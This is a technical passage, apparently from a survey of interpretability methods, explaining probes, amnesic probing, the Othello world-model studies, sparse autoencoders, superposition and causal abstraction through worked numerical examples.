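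Garg applied this to well-known claims about language models. Probes had read users' age, gender, education and economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short runs of characters or words in the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them. Probes for the locations of places did outperform a text baseline. The spelling of a place name explained 61% of the variation in world coordinates, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining variation. Within New York City, however, the probes did no better than predictions from the names' spelling.

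A baseline built from simple features of the text depends on which features the researcher thinks of, and a more sophisticated analysis might raise it. The baseline also doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

### Removing what a probe reads

Amnesic probing tests for use by deleting the property and watching what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe and then removed its direction from every activation. For a single direction $w$, the edit is

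$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every input and the probe can no longer tell the cases apart. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe beat guessing the commonest label. They then compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues tried this on the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Removing information about parts of speech meant removing 264 directions, and it reduced BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing as many random directions left accuracy at 90%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but removing that property did not reduce BERT's accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). When BERT had to predict hidden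 words, the loss was under one percentage point. Across six properties, they found no significant relation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it reduced accuracy.

This shows that BERT made little use of phrase beginnings after that point. Earlier layers might have used them already, and the network might still hold them in a non-linear form. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Removing grammatical relations between words reduced accuracy to 7%, but this meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random reduced accuracy to 12%. In the addition example, deleting the direction a probe uses to add the ones digits would make many answers wrong even if the network never computes a carry, because the network needs the digits themselves.

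As a network trains, how well a probe reads a concept can also change differently from how much the training loss depends on that concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through the training of two small language models. Probe scores mostly rose and then levelled off, while the loss's sensitivity to the directions the probes read often peaked and then fell. This sensitivity first peaked before the probe score rose most steeply for 11 of the concepts in one model and 9 in the other.

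### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network did almost as well when its training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

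Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

The researchers also tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, let the network continue, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

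In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion about non-linearity. They used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the black and white labels.

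If you know any two of a disc's colour, whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine", you can work out the third, as with the variables of the noisy line. A network that stores "mine" and the turn therefore has enough information to determine the colour, but a linear probe can't combine the two. It can still read which squares are empty. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified these perfectly and guessed the colours of the discs would score about 76%, close to what the linear probes achieved. The hidden layer in the first probes was converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that "mine" and "yours" also suit the task better than colours do, because the network has to predict moves for both sides in turn.

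A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. If Li and colleagues had stopped at linear probes, they might have decided that the network had no model of the board. The right variable also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

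Garg's floor supports the new labels. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc, but could not work out which discs had changed colour since, scored 80% on black, white and empty. The linear probe for those labels scored less. For "mine", "yours" and empty, the floor was 81% and the probe scored 99%, so the network must have worked out most of the colour changes. (Nanda and colleagues report only about 35% for an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would do better than that, so this comparison flatters the probe.)

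*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further evidence for the hypothesis in seven families of models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games with different rules. They could edit a network's representation of one game's board almost as well with the other game's probes as with its own. When they instead gave one game a scrambled vocabulary, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After one rotation per layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way.

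The network probably combines its representation of the board with shortcuts to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still changed moves late in the game. These results complicate a common account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates the board and then finds the legal moves.

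The version trained on championship games gives a stronger reason for caution. Non-linear probes read over 90% of its squares correctly, but it failed the tests by Vafa and colleagues. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics* that it accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. A network therefore does not always base its moves on the board that a probe can read. In the network trained on random games, Cao and colleagues used unusual jumps between successive activations to detect illegal moves. This gave an AUROC of 0.68, which rose to 0.75 when they used features from a sparse autoencoder.

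### When the data change

Monitoring a model in use requires probes that work on data unlike their training examples, and some probes do. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate true from false statements, using only comparisons of numbers. In Garg's analysis, these probes scored 97% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier with the same training scored 49%. This transfer is much better evidence than success on the number comparisons that the probes detect more than wording, because wording alone predicted which comparisons were true with at least 97% accuracy.

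*Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model has confused which entity in a text has which obligation. The probes were not retrained when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed. Under each change, they detected this confusion better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, they did better in five of the six.

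Probes are less robust to other shifts. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto found that a direction for truth in medical answers was largely stable within medicine but failed on some new datasets. Question format did not explain the failures, so they suspect the probe had partly learned the structure of particular datasets.

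A probe's score can fall even when the network still represents the property. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct got worse on new kinds of task, especially those with long answers. New linear probes trained on each task still worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probes' direction no longer captured it.

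Sometimes a probe scores lower on new data because the inputs contain less information about the variable. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies should receive. On data with noisier studies, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the maximum share that could be explained from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered slightly more of the explainable variation than before.

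## Concepts as directions: superposition and sparse dictionaries

A linear probe finds a direction for a concept that a researcher has already named. To find a network's variables without naming them first, researchers have to assume something about how the network stores them. Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The term covers several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

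### Reading a direction and adding one

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, separate these claims. The hypothesis can mean that some direction $w$ reads a concept, so that $w \cdot h$ is high when the concept is present in the activation $h$. It can mean that adding a direction $v$ to the activation changes the concept. In the formal version that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses, adding a concept's direction raises the probability that the concept applies. Or it can mean that activations are made of concept directions,

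$$h = b + x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 + \dots,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength.

The best direction for reading a concept is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a model stores how French a text is along $(1, 0)$ and how formal it is along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ makes the text more French without changing its formality. But reading Frenchness with $(1, 0)$ would also pick up some formality, because the two directions aren't perpendicular. To read Frenchness alone, we need $w = (1, -0.75)$, whose dot product is 1 with the French direction and 0 with the formal one. Adding $w$ to the activation would raise Frenchness by 1.56 and lower formality by 0.94. The reading and editing directions match only when the features are perpendicular. This is one reason a probe can fail as an editing tool, as it did when Ehrlich and colleagues tried to edit a network's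 beliefs.

Yao and colleagues generalize this point. If we re-express every activation $h$ as $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, a direction $v$ that we add to activations becomes $Av$, but a direction $w$ that we use to read them becomes $A^{-\top}w$. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. To convert one into the other, we have to choose how to measure angles. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one proposal, a "causal inner product" meant to make interventions meaningful.

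*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argued that concepts become directions because of how a model learns next-token probabilities, not because of a particular architecture. Zhou and Klindt's theorem on classifiers rests on a similar argument.

### Five features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which disappointed researchers' early hope that single neurons would be a network's variables. One reason is that the next layer can read any direction as easily as it can read one neuron, so training does little to align concepts with neurons. Zhou and Klindt note that a network that recovers the latents behind its data only up to a linear mixture will almost certainly have neurons that respond to combinations of them. The other reason is that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own. They can store more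 features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon:

$$f_k = \big(\cos 72°(k-1),\ \sin 72°(k-1)\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 5.$$

If the horizontal and vertical coordinates are the network's two neurons, the horizontal neuron responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbouring directions and cos 144° = −0.81 between directions two corners apart. The table shows the readout for each feature, calculated as the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction.

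| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A threshold of 0.4 gives the right answer in the first two cases. In the third, it wrongly detects feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3. No other method could do better from the activation alone, because $f_1 + f_3 = 0.62 f_2$, which means that features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62.

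Such collisions are tolerable if the features are rare. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 81% of cases, but if each is present 5% of the time, this falls to 2.3%. The network can then represent three extra features while making only occasional mistakes.

Superposition works much better in spaces with more dimensions, because random directions overlap less. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each one must be recoverable by a linear readout. The paper treats linear recoverability as a separate assumption, since activations could be sums of feature directions without every feature being linearly recoverable.

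### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $z$, one for each entry, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

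ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, usually of length 1, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many of them as the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

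In this example, the dictionary's five entries are the pentagon directions and $\lambda = 0.1$. The encoder computes the five readings, multiplies each by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45. When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0). The encoder turns the reading of 1 into a coefficient of 1 and the neighbours' readings of 0.31 into zero. The decoder returns (1, 0), and the loss is 0.1. Entries 2 and 5 could also rebuild (1, 0), with coefficients of 1.62 each, but the loss would then be 0.32, so the penalty favours the correct description, which uses only entry 1.

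When features 1 and 3 are both present, the wrong description has the lower loss. The encoder gives entry 2 a coefficient of 0.45 and every other entry zero. The rebuilt activation is slightly too short, and the total loss is about 0.07. The true description, with entries 1 and 3 at full strength, would have a loss of 0.2. So even with a perfect dictionary, a sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation well and still activate the entries for the wrong features.

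The method became popular in 2023, when two groups trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers. Their dictionaries had entries that responded to DNA sequences and legal terms, among other things (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In 2024 researchers extended the method to GPT-4 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. Many hoped that a large enough dictionary would list every feature in a model, so that people could check, for example, whether it would ever lie. That hope depends on the entries being variables the network itself uses, rather than just one convenient way to describe its activations.

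### Different runs, different entries

If a dictionary's entries were the network's own variables, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should contain them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of two dictionaries as closely as they could, and counted a pair as shared if the two entries' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction) and their decoder directions did too. Dictionaries with about 33,000 entries shared 42% of them on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30% on Llama 3 8B.

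Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Dictionaries trained with the penalty on coefficients agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries.

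Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their test was easier to pass, however, because it compared only decoder directions and allowed several entries to match the same one. Deleting some of the stable entries from the rebuilt activations harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

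The unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Each run had found the plane but divided it differently, just as different factorings divide the same four states of the noisy line. Longer training didn't remove the problem in GPT-2, where about 8% of the entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

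### Splitting, combining and absorbing

Larger dictionaries can capture information that smaller ones miss, but they can also split existing entries into more specific ones. In one early example, an entry for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, split into three when researchers trained a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 entries by moving entries from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these entries made the rebuilt activations more accurate because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others made them less accurate because they duplicated what was already there.

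Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each of three colours and three shapes has six entries, and it uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses one. Because training rewards using few entries, it can favour "blue square" over "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first, and it split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

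In the best recent defence of dictionaries, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this is temporary. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed list. Under further conditions, they prove that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once. They also prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list should still learn the most common features, if it can use the right number of entries at a time. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones.

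The theorem avoids combined entries such as "blue square" by requiring feature strengths to vary. One such entry is enough to represent both features if blue and square always occur in the same proportion, but not if a shape can be strongly square and only faintly blue. Whether real features vary this way has to be tested empirically.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. They also found that some features disappeared in larger dictionaries and returned in still larger ones. A dictionary with 512 entries had one for words beginning with "a", which fired on at least 88% of the words in each group of these words they checked. At 2,048 entries, its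 nearest equivalent fired on only 24% of the words beginning with "ab", because a separate entry fired on them instead. At 131,072 entries, the general entry had returned and fired on 95% of the "ab" words.

This is good evidence that some entries aren't just a result of the chosen dictionary size. It doesn't show that the list of features exists, since the proofs assume it does, and Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on residual streams. The disappearance of the "a" entry also depended on the settings, and it no longer happened when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries at once as the largest.

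Splitting does little harm if people can see it, but a related failure, called absorption, is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an entry in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". Another entry, specific to "short", fired instead and carried some of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting that entry sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short", but deleting only the part of its direction unrelated to "starts with S" had no significant effect.

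The penalty on coefficients encourages absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate entries would describe the word "short" with coefficients of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions needs a coefficient of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and rebuilds the activation just as well. The dictionary can then leave the "starts with S" entry inactive whenever "short" appears. In simulations, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one feature occurred only together with another, but not when the features were independent. They also found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by others.

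Partly for this reason, no dictionary identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples while the dictionaries did not. But someone who already knows which property to monitor can usually label some examples, and then a probe is the safer choice. Peng and others reached this conclusion in 2025 and recommended dictionaries for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones.

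### Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its entries have clear meanings. A language model describes an entry from examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict what other text will activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to dictionaries from Pythia models with random weights. In many settings the scores were close to those for trained models. When they gave each token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The test therefore measures something, but it could be structure in the text that even a random network passes on.

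In random networks, most entries responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Entries from random networks are also less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries reappeared across runs. Stable entries in a trained network are therefore unlikely to come from the text and the architecture alone.

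Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

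On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries whose entries had to stay close to random starting directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single entries that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject without changing others.

These results are less damaging than they look, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Each entry could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training might push it towards. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the entries completely, one kind of dictionary accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 instead of 0.73 on changing facts. The exception was matching single entries to concepts. In one setting, completely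 random directions scored 0.70 on this, the same as trained ones, because some of the more than 70,000 entries will fit a concept by luck.

The tests may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for dictionaries. On two of them, a dictionary's score could fall during training, which would mean that training made it worse. Even the most reliable measure, which covers 113 datasets, distinguished poorly between dictionaries of similar design. A tie between trained and random dictionaries on such tests is therefore weak evidence that the trained ones have learned nothing, and a high score is equally weak evidence that they have found the network's variables.

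Tests with known answers avoid this problem, and the results have been mixed at best. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which some features occurred only alongside others. The autoencoders rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones. Even finding the right direction may not be enough. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small audit of a GPT-2 dictionary, looked for entries matching 83 concepts and found that 14% of those recovered had no causal effect.

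A more basic complaint is that nobody has said what an entry's coefficient should equal. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose the log-probability of a concept. They prove that a model's final activation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, rather than of all combinations of their values. The proof assumes conditions like those of *I Predict Therefore I Am*, including that text reveals its concepts almost completely. A log-probability of zero means certainty, so a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero would push every concept towards being present. The researchers therefore apply the penalty to the probabilities, and they report better results than sparse autoencoders.

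### Circles and curves

Some concepts need more than one direction. The days of the week repeat, so a line running from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days farthest apart. A circle of period 7, like the circles on which Llama 3.1 adds numbers, keeps neighbouring days together. Yao and colleagues point out that this representation is still linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace. But no single direction in that plane can separate the days and preserve their cyclic order.

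A curve is also useful for storing counts, even though counts don't repeat, because it lets the next layer pick out a value in the middle of the range with a linear reading. If a network stored the count $n$ along a straight line, any linear reading would only rise or only fall with $n$, so it couldn't peak at 7. If the network stored $n$ on the curve $(n, n^2)$ instead, the linear reading $14n - n^2 - 48$ would be 1 when $n$ is 7 and zero or less for every other whole number.

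In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the positions in between.

A dictionary can describe such a curve in two ways. A few entries can span the subspace that contains it, with their coefficients together giving the position on the curve. Or each entry can cover a short stretch of the curve and be active only there. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, with some stretches covered by several redundant entries. They use this to explain some of the earlier disappointing results, since different training runs can divide the curve in different places,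 and increasing a single entry's coefficient pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

This defends sparse autoencoders as a source of evidence but gives up the claim that each entry is one of the network's variables. The variable would be the day of the week, and each entry would represent part of it. Bhalla and colleagues try to reconstruct the variable by grouping entries that tend to fire together or tend not to, since entries covering different parts of a curve rarely fire at once. They consider this method the best option for now, but unreliable because some entries respond to several things.

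Peng and colleagues think that the single-direction view can still hold despite this objection. They show that ordinary features whose strengths are correlated can also produce curved shapes, and that small sets of dictionary entries recover the curves for dates and colours. The activations alone may not be enough to determine whether a circle is one variable with two dimensions or two variables that always change together. One way to investigate is to change one coordinate without the other and check whether the network still behaves coherently.

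### Decomposing the weights

All of these methods start from activations, which reflect the data as well as the network. A dictionary trained on text about San Francisco may contain an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge is common in the data, even if no part of the network treats it specially. An alternative is to split the weights into pieces,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n,$$

and look for pieces that each do one job, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Because the pieces add up to the actual weights, no part of the computation is left over. A dictionary, by contrast, rebuilds activations with some error, and the network may depend on what is missing.

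Many sets of pieces add up to the same weights, however. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one piece for each input, while the second needs both. If they are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs only one piece and the first needs both. The weights are the same in both cases, so the choice between the splits still depends on the data. It also depends on how someone chooses to balance the number of pieces against the simplicity of each one, much as the entries a dictionary learns depend on its size and sparsity penalty.

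## Causal abstraction: when a network carries out an algorithm

Researchers use sparse dictionaries and weight decompositions to look for a network's parts. They can also start from an algorithm, such as schoolbook addition, and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction is a theory of what carrying out an algorithm means. Roughly, the effects of interventions on the algorithm must match the effects of corresponding interventions on the network.

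### When a simple model fits a detailed one

The theory grew out of a problem with models at different levels of detail. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) recounts the example that motivated Rubenstein and co-authors in 2017. Experiments seemed to contradict each other about whether raising total cholesterol increased or reduced the risk of heart disease, because the two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, have different effects.

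Suppose a risk score equals LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 170 and a score of 70. Raising LDL to 130 brings the total to 180 and the score to 80. Raising HDL to 60 instead also brings the total to 180, but the score falls to 60. A model that contains only total cholesterol and risk therefore can't predict the score when the total rises to 180.

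To state the requirement exactly, let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the simple one. A map $\tau$ turns each state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and a map $\omega$ turns interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. If $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ is the state that $L$ reaches under the intervention $i$, then $H$ is an exact transformation of $L$ when

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

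for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the intervention and run the simple model. For cholesterol, $\tau$ adds LDL and HDL together, and $\omega$ turns both of the interventions above into "set the total to 180". The right side is therefore the same in both cases, but the left side gives a score of 80 in one and 60 in the other.

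The maps may leave out some of the detailed states and interventions, but they must reach every state of $H$ and every intervention on it that we care about. If one intervention fixes everything that another fixes, its translation must fix everything that the other's translation fixes.

Beckers and Halpern proposed stricter definitions in 2019, including for cases where each variable in the simple model summarises a cluster of variables in the detailed one. At about the same time, Geiger and co-authors began applying these ideas to neural networks. They first swapped activations between inputs to study how a language model stores whether one word implies another.

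### Separate neurons for separate variables

The strictest version is constructive abstraction. It assigns each variable $X$ of the algorithm its own group of neurons, $\Pi_X$, and a rule $\pi_X$ that converts the group's activations into a value of $X$. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Together the rules determine $\tau$ and $\omega$. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for this $\tau$ and $\omega$.

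A network built by hand shows how this works. Take the schoolbook algorithm again, with the answer written as $10(T + C) + D$, where $D$ is the last digit of the ones sum $S$. The network has six neurons,

$$n_1 = n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(S - 9), \quad n_2 = n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(S - 10), \quad n_5 = S, \quad n_6 = T,$$

and its output is $10(n_6 + n_1 - n_2) + n_5 - 10(n_3 - n_4)$. The difference $n_1 - n_2$ is 0 when $S$ is at most 9 and 1 when $S$ is 10 or more, so these two neurons form the group for the carry. The neurons $n_3$, $n_4$ and $n_5$ give the last digit, and $n_6$ gives the tens sum.

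An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry of 1, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has a carry of 0. Replacing the base's carry with the source's makes the algorithm output 10(8 + 0) + 1 = 81. The matching intervention on the network copies the values of $n_1$ and $n_2$ from the source run into the base run.

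| Run | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $n_5$ | $n_6$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ from 18 + 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 81 |
| 27 + 64, with only $n_1$ from 18 + 11 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 71 |

The third run matches the algorithm, and so would a swap between any other pair of sums. The last run doesn't correspond to any intervention on the algorithm. No sum produces $n_1 = 0$ and $n_2 = 1$, so the rule for the carry doesn't have to assign a value to that combination.

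A smaller network could give the same answers by outputting $10 n_6 + n_5$, though none of its neurons would play the role of the carry. Copying in the value of $n_5$ from its run on 18 + 11 would give 89, copying $n_6$ would give 31, and copying both would give 29.

Geiger and colleagues show that every simplification of this kind consists of three steps: ignoring some variables, merging groups of others into single variables, and merging some of their values. The six-neuron network has no variables to ignore, but nine pairs of values for $n_1$ and $n_2$, from (1, 0) to (9, 8), become "carry 1". Geiger and colleagues connect merging values to a point about explanation. If a bird pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, 27 + 64 starts with a 9 because the ones digits carry, not because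 they sum to exactly 11.

### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep their variables this separate. Suppose two neurons store the carry and the tens sum in a mixed form:

$$h_1 = 0.8\,C - 0.6\,T, \qquad h_2 = 0.6\,C + 0.8\,T.$$

For 27 + 64 the activation is (−4.0, 7.0), and for 18 + 11 it is (−1.2, 1.6). If we copy only $h_1$ from the source, later layers that undo the mixing will compute a carry of 3.24 and a tens sum of 6.32, which makes the answer 96.6. If we copy both neurons, we also copy the tens sum, and the answer is 21.

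The solution is to change coordinates before the swap. An alignment map $\varphi$ is an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates, some of which we assign to the algorithm's variables. Here $\varphi$ is a rotation that turns $(h_1, h_2)$ back into $(C, T)$. We replace (1, 8) with (0, 8) and rotate back, which gives (−4.8, 6.4) and an answer of 81. In general, the new activation is

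$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the carry's coordinates taken from } \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

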